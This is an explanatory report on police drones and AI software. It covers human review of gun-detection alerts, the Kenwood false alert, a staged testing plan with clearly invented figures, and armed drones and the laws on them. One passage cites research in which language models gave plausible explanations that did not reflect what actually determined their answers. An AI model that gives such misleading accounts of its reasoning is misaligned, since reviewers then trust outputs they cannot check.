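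Suppose each airborne drone needs a pilot's full judgement 10 per cent of the time. With four drones, two or more need it at once about 5 per cent of the time. This rises to 19 per cent with eight drones and 34 per cent with twelve. Real emergencies would make the overlap worse, because a shooting in a crowded street can produce many calls and alerts in the same few minutes.

Cummings and Guerlain tested a similar limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Operators handling 16 missiles performed significantly worse and were less aware of what was going on. Performance also appeared to fall sharply once an operator was busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

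The missile results don't show that a police pilot can safely handle 12 drones, because the missiles were highly automated and nobody had to decide from video whether a stranger was holding a phone. A police force could let one pilot oversee several drones in transit and assign a separate person to each drone that is watching somebody. Miami Beach goes further and assigns two people to a single drone.

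### When software does the reviewer's own analysis

A person reviewing a gun detector's alert only has to decide whether the object in the picture is a gun. Newer software can summarize an emergency call, describe an hour of video or recommend which incident should get a drone. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review can work for tools like the gun detector but breaks down for software built on general-purpose AI, such as large language models.

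Their argument starts by dividing the work between a narrow tool and a human reviewer. The tool does one defined task with a known error rate and produces a score or a label. The reviewer decides whether to act, adding what the tool lacks, such as knowledge of the situation, rather than repeating its calculation. For example, a pilot who knows that the caller's neighbour carries a walking stick can take that into account when judging an alert about a rifle.

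Relins and Birks say that general-purpose AI takes over the analysis that the reviewer was supposed to contribute. To find a mistake in a summary of a long emergency call, the reviewer must know what a correct summary would contain. A reviewer who already knows this didn't need the software, and one who doesn't has to listen to the whole call, which is the work the software was meant to save. They conclude that a police force can't have both the full saving in staff time and meaningful human review.

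An explanation from the software may not help. Relins and Birks cite research in which language models gave plausible reasons that didn't reflect what had determined their answers. A reviewer who finds the explanation convincing may therefore become more confident without learning anything about whether the answer is right.

This argument is strong for omissions. If a summary leaves out the caller's remark that the "gun" is a toy, the reviewer can discover this only by listening to the recording. The argument is weaker for specific claims, because checking an answer is often quicker than producing it. If software reports that a man put something in his pocket at 7.03, a reviewer can check that moment in the video. The software could save time even if a person checked every such claim, although nobody would be checking for events it did not report.

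Relins and Birks want police to prefer narrow tools and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can measure how it behaves in particular policing tasks. They would also count a product as general-purpose if any step in it uses a general-purpose model, however narrow the product looks. Under that definition, a drone programme's dispatch assistant would be general-purpose if it used a language model to summarise calls, but a purpose-built gun detector would not. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it presents an argument rather than an experiment. Kenwood also complicates their preference for narrow tools, because Omnilert's detector is narrow and has a simple output, yet the human check still failed.

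### How to make oversight work

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about human oversight, though they agree that it fails easily. Their framework covers medicine and other fields as well as safety decisions like those in policing. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person sign off on every alert has no value if it prevents no mistakes.

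They describe three goals for a human check, from least to most demanding. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when a drone pilot takes over from a failing autopilot. Error detection is harder because the person must notice a wrong output that may look normal. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review of a drone's alerts is therefore most promising where trained pilots already judge the video better than the software does. If the software became clearly more accurate,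 a pilot who overruled it could add errors, and the police would need to find out which of the pilot's interventions helped.

Gaube and colleagues also want oversight at more than one level. One person should be able to stop a wrong alert as it happens, another should study many alerts over weeks and correct the system, and a compliance officer should enforce the rules. Baltimore County's immediate reviewers did their job, but a person who examined the whole arrangement beforehand might have asked why 15 people received each alert, or tried opening a cancelled one on a phone. The inspector general later recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, move staff from text messages to Omnilert's app and hold training twice a year.

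The framework suggests how to write a better rule than "keep a human in the loop", as does Isaacs and colleagues' task-by-task scale of autonomy. The framework is a proposal, though, and doesn't prove that a police force that follows it will make fewer mistakes. A useful rule would name the decision, the person who makes it and the evidence that person must look at first. Gwinnett County, for example, leaves the launch decision to an analyst. A department could also require a pilot to watch live video before telling officers that somebody is armed, and require a supervisor's approval before a drone follows a person whom only the software has flagged.

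### Who gets the blame?

Some critics think the main purpose of a nominal reviewer is to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault for looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned one person to watch, for hours at a time, a car that seldom required her to intervene, and people are known to do that kind of monitoring badly.

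The early statements about Kenwood followed a similar pattern. Omnilert told CBS News that its system had "operated as designed" and that its involvement ended when the district marked the event resolved. The superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do and that people have to verify its alerts. These statements made the principal the obvious person to blame, although Omnilert's reviewers had approved the image and the district had chosen who would receive it.

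The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. The officials include the head of school safety, who had correctly cancelled the alert. The students say that school officials failed to set up adequate procedures, so the claim against him may concern how he ran the system rather than his decision that evening. The students want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert or similar products until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

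An officer who has a clear picture and plenty of time, but sends armed colleagues without looking at it, should have to answer for that. Gaube and colleagues object to arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A pilot who watches eight video feeds and has ten seconds to approve each alert is in that position. If the department disciplines the pilot after a wrongful stop, the next pilot will work under the same conditions.

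## How can a system be tested in stages before police rely on it?

Police can first run a system where its mistakes affect nobody, then let it affect more people each time it meets a condition they wrote down in advance. Much of this is already in British guidance. But the main drone trial programmes in Britain and the United States publicise flights and successes rather than error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the drones passed a test.

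### Why a demonstration is not a test

A vendor's demonstration shows that a drone can do something once, in conditions the vendor chose, but a police force needs to know how often it will fail on a wet night with a poor radio link and a tired pilot. Saviolo, the engineer who warned about gradual failures, argues in HSToday that demonstrations also leave out the pilot's job and the drone's upkeep, and seldom make clear what should prompt a pilot to take over or how the drone performs after many flights in a row. He advises buyers to ask for results with weak satellite signals, interrupted links, poor visibility and a realistic workload.

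Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, makes a similar point with NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity. A prototype reaches level 6 when it works in a "relevant" environment and level 7 when it works in the environment where people will use it. A gun detector that spots a replica pistol in an empty car park at noon might be at level 6, but police need one that works above a crowded street. Cummings used driverless cars as her main example of a technology that companies had oversold. Some of her doubts are out of date given Waymo's later crash record, but her distinction still applies to any new product.

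She adds that a system is only as mature as its least mature part. The Boeing 737 had flown for more than fifty years, but the 737 MAX had new control software, which she puts at about level 5 or 6. Similarly, a drone that has flown thousands of times can carry a gun detector that nobody has tested in the air.

### What police and regulators already test

The most detailed guidance is *Data-driven technologies* (2025), from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. It covers the overt use of such technologies in police operations. One part, *Embed*, divides testing into alpha tests, which run a tool on historical data in a laboratory, and beta tests, which run it in a real operational setting. The tests should provide clear evidence that the tool is robust, accurate and effective. They should also show that it works better than existing methods or gives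 the police a new capability. If the tool fails on either count, the project lead should consider sending it back for redesign or dropping it.

A force could approve automatic gun detection as a "new capability" without checking whether it spots guns better than a pilot watching the same video.

The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* tells forces to use precision and recall rather than overall accuracy when looking for rare events. If 10 people in a crowd of 10,000 carry guns, software that never raises an alert is 99.9 per cent accurate, even though it misses all 10. The College's *Evolve* (2025) also tells forces to retest any system they buy, using their own operational data, because the supplier's figures aren't enough.

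In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has developed standard tests for drones and their pilots. A 2018 national standard for public-safety drones includes ten of them, NIST reports. Pilots line up the drone's camera with black rings inside white buckets, read hazard labels and fly figures of eight through gates. Departments can build the course cheaply and compare scores. By October 2021, NIST had validated 20 tests with help from emergency responders, according to its *Standard Test Methods for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). These tests measure handling and flying skill, so a drone could pass them all even if its software mistakes phones for guns.

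The Federal Aviation Administration's BEYOND programme tests drones in real airspace. Its eight lead participants, mostly state and local bodies, made 70,563 flights between 2020 and 2024, of which 48,383 were beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), according to the FAA's *BEYOND*. Some of them expanded in stages. In Memphis, FedEx obtained permission in March 2022 to fly BVLOS at a site away from the airport, with observers watching the sky. It flew at the airport that October, still with observers, and without them in August 2023. The FAA's *BEYOND Phase II Tabletop Exercise* (2026) describes how officials talked through the plans before any flights over open runways and taxiways.

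The FAA's summary of the programme gives no total for crashes or near misses, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. The flights also involved many different aircraft, and much of the work was parcel delivery and inspection. The government is still expanding the programme. In August 2026 it announced up to eight more lead participants and named public-safety missions among the problems they would work on, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026). The announcement describes this as the launch of Phase 2, but according to the FAA's page, Phase 2 began in 2025 and runs until 2029.

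Basic flight safety still needs work too. In October 2026 the FAA funded 19 research projects, several on avoiding other aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* adds that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, had found gaps in planning for reliable communications and collision avoidance.

Britain's equivalent is the BVLOS Pathway Programme, run by the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which is testing drones as first responders in cities and the countryside. The council worked with the aviation regulator on an operations manual and a risk model, and all 47 participating forces submit data every month. The NPCC's *Transforming Policing from Above* reports nearly 54,000 drone deployments of all kinds in a year and credits drones with finding almost 1,500 high-risk missing people. It gives no figures for failures and no conditions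 for moving from trial to routine use.

Police forces are at different stages of adopting drones. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, already flies them from seven docks as part of its daily work and plans up to 14 sites within two years, Professional Security reports. Bedfordshire's first trial begins in early 2027, according to Bedford Independent's *Bedfordshire Police to trial 'first responder' drones in skies above Bedford* (2026).

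### Six stages for a gun detector

The sequence below combines the alpha and beta tests, small pilots and continuing reviews that the College recommends. No single piece of guidance sets out the whole sequence, and the division into six stages is a proposal. The stages follow an imaginary product, software that flags possible guns in drone video, and the numbers are invented.

| Stage | What police measure | Go on if | Go back if |
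|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and bench tests | Errors on new images, and what happens when the video link fails | It finds at least 90% of guns | It misses that target or fails unpredictably |
| The force's own recordings | Errors by height, lighting and group, and pilots' errors on the same clips | It does at least as well as the pilots | It does worse in conditions where police would use it |
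| Shadow mode | Live alerts, missed guns, delays and breakdowns | It finds guns that pilots missed, and at least 1 alert in 10 is right | It does clearly worse than it did on recordings |
| Supervised trial on low-risk calls | How often pilots believe false alerts | It would add more true gun reports than false ones | It would add more false ones, or an alert reaches officers unchecked |
| Limited use | What happens to people on calls with and without the software | An independent evaluator finds a benefit | The end date passes without that finding, or more people get hurt |
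| Wider use with monitoring | Alerts, stops, complaints and samples of unflagged video | Results stay within set limits | Errors exceed the limits, or the software, camera or use changes |

Bench tests come first because they are cheap and safe. The College asks for tests on data the software wasn't trained on, and for security staff to try to break into the system. Simulation isn't on its list but is useful, because engineers can cut a simulated drone's video link hundreds of times without endangering anyone. Suppose the detector finds 92 per cent of the guns in new images and passes this stage.

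The force then tries the software on its own recordings. Few of these will contain a gun, so the force also flies its drones at their normal heights to film volunteers carrying replicas, phones and sticks. It asks its pilots to judge the same clips. In daylight, the software finds 88 of 100 guns and the pilots find 85, a difference too small to show which is better. At night, the software finds 52 and the pilots find 74. The force therefore sends the night-time version back and continues with daylight only.

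Analysts can also use the recordings for what the College calls a bias audit, in which they compare the software's errors across groups of people. For a gun detector, they could film volunteers with different skin tones holding the same phone in the same light. This would test the doubt that Taki Allen's grandfather raised after the Kenwood arrest.

#### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the detector runs on live video but nobody acts on its alerts. The College's version is a beta test in which a few officers try a tool on live data, and the force ensures that the results don't affect the public. The College also tells forces to lock the software first so that it can't change during the test. A stricter version would also hide the alerts from the pilot, because a pilot who sees one will find it hard to ignore.

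Suppose the detector processes video from 2,000 daylight calls and raises an alert on 120 of them. Reviewers later find that 20 alerts were right and 100 were wrong, so precision is about 17 per cent. Pilots had missed 3 of those 20 guns, so the software would have added 3 detections.

To look for guns that the detector missed, reviewers check 500 of the 1,880 calls without an alert, chosen at random, and find one. That suggests about 4 missed guns in all, which would mean the detector found 20 out of 24. But because this estimate rests on a single case, the number missed could be from 1 to about 21, so the detector may have found 95 per cent of the guns or only about half. The force could narrow this range by reviewing every call on which officers later recorded a weapon.

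In shadow mode, the software may correctly flag a gun that the pilot has missed, and nobody will warn the officers. But the police don't yet know how far to trust the alerts, and in this example five in six are false. Passing them on could put someone else in danger.

#### When alerts start to affect people

The College calls its review of the alpha and beta tests the final checkpoint before live deployment, and it requires the chief constable to sign off the decision to deploy. The chief constable should sign off before the supervised trial starts, because from then on a false alert can affect somebody. The people affected will experience the trial as real policing, even when police call it a pilot.

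Low-risk calls involve few guns, so this stage mainly tests the human check. In the invented trial, the pilot checks each alert, and a supervisor must agree that it is right before anyone tells the officers. In training sessions, the force also shows pilots recorded false alerts, and the pilots accept 8 per cent of them as correct. The force can also rehearse the rest of the chain, including a cancelled alert like the one at Kenwood.

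The detector raised 50 false alerts per 1,000 calls in shadow mode. If pilots believe 8 per cent of them and the supervisor catches none, officers will hear about 4 guns that don't exist for every 1,000 calls. They will also hear about at most 1.5 real guns that the pilots would have missed. In Taylor's experiment, a false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone. The detector therefore fails at this stage, even though it passed the earlier tests.

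The vendor changes the software so that it raises an alert only when the object stays in view for several seconds. The new version is tested again on the recordings and in shadow mode, where it raises 10 false alerts per 1,000 calls and would find 1 additional real gun. If pilots still believe 8 per cent of false alerts, they will pass on 0.8 false reports of a gun to officers per 1,000 calls, so the detector narrowly passes. But the force has to measure that percentage again, because pilots may trust the software more once it is right more often.

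The next stage is limited use, for example on daylight calls about weapons in one district. The College asks for an "outcome evaluation" of a project's benefits. For a gun detector, this should include what happens to the people in the video. The force could switch the alerts on for some randomly chosen calls and compare the results with those from the other calls. Suppose officers now draw their guns on 20 per cent of these calls, and the alerts would cut that to 15 per cent. A trial would need about 900 calls with the alerts and 900 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would take about a year in a district with five such calls a day.

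If wider use follows, the College wants a senior person to be able to halt it, a public register of deployments and a clear way for people to complain. The force should also decide beforehand what would trigger a halt. If the system averages 10 false alerts per 1,000 calls, a month with 1,000 calls would produce 20 or more by chance about once in 300 months. The force could therefore suspend the alerts whenever false alerts reached 20 in a month.

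Drone pilots need monitoring too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation erodes the skills and attention people need to oversee it. The paper is about software agents, not drones, but a pilot who believed 8 per cent of false alerts in the first month could believe a much larger share by the second year. The force can check for this by repeating the test with recorded alerts.

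The College also warns about "project drift", when police begin to use a tool outside the limits they agreed. A detector that has passed tests for incidents involving reported gunmen should be tested on recordings again before it scans a festival. Adding a different ability means starting again with bench tests. That may happen soon. In *Within line of sight*, Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales, reports that small civilian drones are already getting face recognition and software that analyses how people walk.

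### How much testing is enough?

The rule of thumb for crash rates, which puts the upper limit at about 3 in *n* after *n* clean flights, also works for other failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

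(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

The table applies this to a clean run of 162 calls, the length of Fort Worth's pilot, and to longer runs. It also shows how long each run would take at Fort Worth's pace and at Chula Vista's 2023 pace of 4,600 calls a year.

| Clean trials | Failure rates ruled out | Time at Fort Worth's pace | Time at Chula Vista's pace |
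|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | above 1.9% | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 300 | above 1% | 4 months | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 | 3 years | 8 months |
| 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | 31 years | 6.5 years |

A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials. If a force fixes the fault after the first failure and restarts the count, it is testing a new version, and the earlier clean trials no longer count in full.

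The trials also have to be independent. At 30 frames a second, a minute of video contains 1,800 images, but if they all show the same man holding the same phone, they amount to roughly one test of the detector. A vendor that counts every frame can make a few afternoons of filming look like a very large trial. Repeated flights over the same streets on the same clear day are not fully independent either.

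Only trials that include a gun can show how often a detector misses one. Ruling out a miss rate above 10 per cent takes about 30 guns with no misses. If one call in 100 shows a visible gun, reaching 30 would take about 3,000 calls, or about three years at Fort Worth's pace. Filming volunteers with replicas is much faster, but the miss rate is still uncertain. The imaginary detector missed 12 of 100 guns in daylight, which is consistent with a true miss rate from about 6 to 20 per cent.

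### More harm, more evidence

The College tells forces to weigh the consequences of each type of error. A force may accept false positives if the worst result is that residents receive burglary leaflets they didn't need, but it should have very little tolerance for false negatives that could get somebody killed.

A force can calculate its tolerable failure rate by dividing the number of failures it would accept in a year by the number of times it will use the system. If it makes 5,000 flights a year and would accept 50 wasted ones, the tolerable rate is 1 per cent, and 300 trials without a failure would be enough. But if it would accept only one false alert every ten years that led to an armed stop of an innocent person, the tolerable rate is 1 in 50,000. That would take 150,000 trials without a failure, as many flights as the force makes in 30 years.

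A local pilot scheme can't provide that much evidence. Forces that run the same version of the software could pool their results, or they could have drone pilots check each alert before it reaches officers. If the pilots believe only 8 per cent of false alerts, the software needs about 12,000 clean trials instead of 150,000. The lower number holds only if the 8 per cent figure is reliable, which is another reason to test the pilots as carefully as the software.

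US defence policy calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapon systems (Wood, 2023, *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*). A police force could also set thresholds in advance, with a separate one for each of a drone's six functions because the worst likely error differs so much between them.

| Function | A serious error | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
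| Flying | The drone hits a helicopter or a person | Crashes and near misses per flight hour, pooled across forces with the same aircraft and software |
| Choosing where to send the drone | An urgent call gets no drone | Staff decisions on the same calls, including a sample that the software rejected |
| Detecting objects | Officers expect a gun that isn't there, or miss a real one | The staged tests above, including the test of the pilots |
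| Following a person or vehicle | Officers stop a stranger after the drone loses its target | Volunteers who walk through crowds and under bridges while observers track who is who |
| Identifying someone | Police arrest the wrong person | Volunteers and strangers filmed from working heights, with error rates for each group |
| Acting on people by loudspeaker or dropped supplies | A frightened person obeys the wrong instruction, or a package hits somebody | Staged drops and announcements, then supervised use with a person's approval each time |

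Dispatch software that summarises emergency calls needs extra checks. The College suggests giving the same material to the software and to an experienced member of staff, then asking an expert which version is better. It also suggests running the software several times on the same text, because its answers can vary. The expert would also need the recording to notice anything that a well-written summary left out.

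### Do pilots ever end?

Critics of police technology worry that a pilot is a quiet way to introduce something permanent. By the time the results arrive, they argue, the police have bought the docks, trained the staff and publicised successes such as finding a missing child. The British programme gives this worry some support. The NPCC article that calls the use of drones as first responders a trial also lists their full integration into local and national policing as a priority for the next five years, before any results that could count against it have been published. In the United States, DroneXL (2026) complains that BEYOND has collected data for six years without leading to the final rule it was supposed to inform. The site favours drones and objects to the delay, but residents can fairly object that open-ended trials can make drones permanent before anyone has judged the results.

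Nashville's police ended their trial after a public outcry, so pilots can be stopped, but it would be better if stopping one didn't depend on an outcry. If a pilot has an expiry date, permission lapses unless somebody reads the results and renews it. The purchase contract should end on the same date, or city officials will feel pressure to keep using what the city has already paid for.

An expiry date won't help if the police can repeat the trial until the system passes. The College says a tool that fails its criteria shouldn't be used more widely without further development and another trial. That is sensible, but a poor system with a 10 per cent chance of passing each trial by luck has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least one of five. Each new trial should therefore use fresh recordings, and the force should publish its failures along with the final pass.

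Someone other than the force and the vendor should judge the results. The College recommends independent evaluation and suggests universities as one source. The Metropolitan Police helps to analyse the data in the NPCC's programme, but it also runs one of the country's most prominent drone programmes. Even scrupulous analysts would find it hard to recommend that their own force ground its drones. Two universities are working on a separate study of the ethics.

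### Can residents agree to a test?

Unlike patients in a drug trial, the people a drone films haven't consented to the test, and software analyses them even in shadow mode. This objection is strong, and no test design fully answers it. Police can reduce the problem by using volunteers for as much of the testing as possible, deleting footage they don't need and announcing where and when a live trial will happen. An elected council can also vote on the trial, which Nashville's never did. A vote gives the trial some democratic authority, but it doesn't replace the consent of the people under the flight path, who may oppose the trial.

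Police also should not treat later approval as consent. The FAA reports that a year after a drone delivery service began in Christiansburg, Virginia, 87 per cent of residents surveyed liked the idea of drone delivery, a much higher share than in surveys elsewhere. People may well get used to police drones too, but the survey is weak evidence of that, because a drone that brings a parcel you ordered is easier to like than one that films your garden.

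The choice of district also affects how representative the test data is. During the College's consultation, StopWatch, a British group that campaigns on stop and search, objected that the draft called police data "potentially" unrepresentative but offered no real remedy. The word "potentially" is still in the final version. If a force mostly flies over a few poor neighbourhoods, its recordings will mostly show the people who live there, and retesting the software on those recordings will repeat the imbalance. Using volunteers from across the city can make a gun detector's test fairer but doesn't change where the drones fly, so the force would also have to report their flight locations.

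Privacy International, a campaign group, doubts that guidance alone will lead officers to lawful decisions and wants specific laws. The College's text mostly sets out what forces "should" do, so a force in a hurry could skip a stage.

### Updates and rare events

Earlier test results may not hold after an update. Cummings notes that a new sensor can require engineers to recalibrate and retrain the software that interprets its data, so even a better camera could make a detector worse. The College asks for a fresh check after any upgrade. If every new version had to repeat all six stages, police would either never update or ignore the rule. A practical compromise is to rerun the test on recordings after each update, which might take one night, and to add a short period in shadow mode when the detector, its alert threshold or the camera has changed. The force should withhold some recordings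 from the vendor, because engineers may otherwise tune the software to the test. It also needs a contract that lets it decide when to install updates, because a vendor that changes the software overnight can invalidate a year of testing.

Some failures will never appear in a trial, however long it lasts. In 2007, six American F-22 fighters were flying across the Pacific when their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications failed as they crossed the international date line. Thousands of flights over the United States would not have revealed the fault. Mitchell and colleagues make a broader version of this argument about AI agents, which can fail in more ways than anyone can list beforehand because they choose their own steps. Dispatch software that works this way would be harder to test than a gun detector with one narrow task.

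Police can test how a system handles some rare events by flying the drone in fog, jamming its signals, handing volunteers unusual objects and simulating ten emergencies at once. The best protection against failures nobody thinks of is to limit the damage by requiring a person's approval, having a quick way to switch the software off and starting with a small deployment.

Finding these failures also depends on people being willing to report them. Wood, who writes about military systems, argues that if every fault brings calls to cancel a project, developers will learn to hide faults instead of fixing them. The same could happen in policing if a vendor loses its contract whenever a trial reveals a problem. But a city can't promise to keep buying a product regardless of the test results. It could pay for the trial separately from the purchase, so that the vendor earns its fee for honest results.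 It could also give the evaluator direct access to the logs, so that finding faults doesn't depend on anyone reporting them.

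## Should an automated drone ever use force?

Police should not let a drone decide by itself to use force. Nobody has shown that software can judge a threat reliably, and in the emergencies that supporters describe, a person can usually decide fast enough. It is harder to say whether a pilot should be able to pepper-spray or ram somebody with a drone. Some American schools are already installing drones for that purpose, though no pilot has yet used one against a real attacker.

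### Who decides to hurt somebody?

The phrase "killer robot" covers machines that differ widely in which decisions they leave to software. With a remote-controlled weapon, a person finds the target, decides to use force and steers the machine. In other systems, software could pick out a target, such as a man who seems to be holding a rifle, but a person would have to approve the attack. An autonomous weapon would choose the target and attack without a person's approval.

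| Type of system | What the software decides | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled force | Nothing about whom to hurt | Police in Dallas killed a man this way in 2016 |
| Force that a person approves | Whom to suggest as a target | No known use by American police |
| Autonomous force | Whom to hurt, and when | No known use by American police |

EFF wrote in 2021 that it had yet to see autonomous armed robots in domestic policing, and nothing reported since contradicts that. Its closest example was the Kargu, a Turkish military drone that it says hunted fighters in Libya in 2020. Experts still dispute whether the Kargu attacked anyone there without a human command.

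If software outlines a man in red and gives a pilot three seconds to object, the pilot will probably accept the suggestion, just as the radiologists often accepted wrong advice. Such a system could be close to autonomous in practice.

### Dallas, San Francisco and Axon

In July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and hid in a parking garage. Officers attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it towards him and set off the charge, killing him. According to Elizabeth Joh's law article *Policing Police Robots* (2016), this was the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. The robot couldn't make independent decisions, so the case is a precedent only for remote-controlled force.

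San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, but reversed the decision within days after a public outcry. Residents learned about the robots only because a new state law made police disclose their military equipment, according to *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (Stanley, 2022), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

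Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, had a similar dispute that year with its ethics board. The board voted against a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and the company paused the project.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, says US police have not used a robot for lethal force since Dallas. Forces elsewhere have used armed drones. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers. In Haiti, a government task force has attacked gangs with explosive drones since 2025, and residents and rights groups say one attack killed at least eight children.

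### Drones for school attacks

Campus Guardian Angel of Austin, Texas, is the company closest to putting such drones into regular use. It keeps small drones in boxes around a school, and when someone there presses a panic button, a team in Austin takes control of them. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a team of pilots, a person who tracks the attacker, another who chooses camera views, a tactical commander and four people who talk to police and school staff. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds and incapacitate them within 60.

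If a student is walking along a corridor with a gun, the pilots use the drone's two-way radio to try to talk the student into putting it down. If somebody is already shooting, the pilots go straight to ramming or pepper gel, a company director says in The New Indian Express' *Drones to fight school shooters?*. The company says artificial intelligence does not operate the drones. Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, reports that the pilots will not wait for police permission in an emergency.

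The company bases its argument on how quickly these attacks happen. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, says in Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) that most mass shootings are over in two minutes, while help takes three to eight. In Uvalde, police took 77 minutes to get close enough to kill the gunman. If somebody is already shooting children, a drone that only distracts him could save lives. A drone can also enter the room before an officer does, which Chris Curran, an education researcher at the University of Florida, considers a benefit for police safety.

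*Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that Florida is the first state to fund and test drones inside schools. The state provided $557,000 for three districts, and Deltona High School is due to have 39 drones. In March, *Photos* (Hartman, 2026) reported that three Florida schools would go live by the end of the month. In May, Marston promised an August start, but Roebuck reported that the sites were still not live by mid-October. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* names the manufacturer as Mithril Defense and lists Colorado and Georgia as the other states with schools due to start this academic year.

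The public demonstrations do not show how well the drones would work in a real attack. At Deltona, three drones circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it. A real attacker would move, shoot at the drones and perhaps hide among other students. Florida lets some trained school staff carry guns, so a pilot 1,000 miles away might have only a few seconds to tell an attacker from a teacher who is trying to stop one.

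Calling the ramming "non-lethal" also understates the danger. The drones weigh about two pounds and can hit somebody at 60 to 70 miles an hour, with roughly two to three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour, which can kill a person if it hits the head. Most people would accept that risk to stop somebody who is killing children, but few would accept it for a student with a toy gun.

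Real attacks are too rare for a small trial to measure the benefit. The New Indian Express cites a count of 233 firearm incidents in US schools in 2025. With roughly 100,000 public schools, that is one incident per school about every 430 years. Three schools together would average one incident in more than 140 years, and many incidents are not mass attacks. The trial will show much sooner how often somebody presses the panic button by mistake and what the pilots do next.

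A rival company, Brecourt Solutions, proposes to disable the gun instead of the person. Its drone would release tiny magnets on contact to jam the weapon's moving parts. The company claims success with pistols, rifles and shotguns, but nobody independent has verified the tests, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?*, a Czech report from November 2026. If the device works, it would avoid much of the objection to hurting people, but a moving gun is harder to hit than the person holding it. The company hopes to sell the device by the end of 2027.

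### What the law allows

In 2015, North Dakota became the first state to permit armed police drones. Rick Becker, a legislator, had written a bill to ban all weapons on them, but the version that passed banned only lethal ones. New Hampshire Public Radio's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015) explains that police could still arm drones with tear gas, rubber bullets, pepper spray and Tasers. Becker tried to extend the ban in 2017, but the state's House of Representatives rejected the proposal, according to Prairie Public's *House rejects further limits on weaponizing drones* (2017). In 2025, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly took up *North Dakota House Bill HB1613* (2025), which rewrites the state's drone rules to cover police robots and defines "autonomously".

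By contrast, Virginia bars its police from deploying weaponised drones, and Minnesota bars police from fitting weapons to theirs. Many other places have no laws protecting people from armed police drones and robots. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for EFF, Guariglia (2026) says that many Americans are realising they lack this protection.

Several proposals would go further. A Massachusetts bill would stop police from using robots to threaten or physically restrain people, according to Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a Montana bill that would apply to everyone, including local police. In January 2026, congressional negotiators added a provision to a spending bill that would ban arming the Department of Homeland Security's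 long-range drones. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard, which was buying such aircraft, had shared no plans to arm them.

Federal aviation law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without the FAA's permission. But the FAA doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, so this rule doesn't apply in a school corridor. The National Police Association (2026), an advocacy group, wants Congress to pass H.R. 3598, which would create a trial of "non-lethal" police drones in dangerous situations. The group says a 2018 aviation act generally stops police from flying drones in federal airspace. That can't be right, because more than 1,000 agencies hold waivers. The obstacle may instead be the weapons rule, although the only equipment the group mentions is cameras and sensors.

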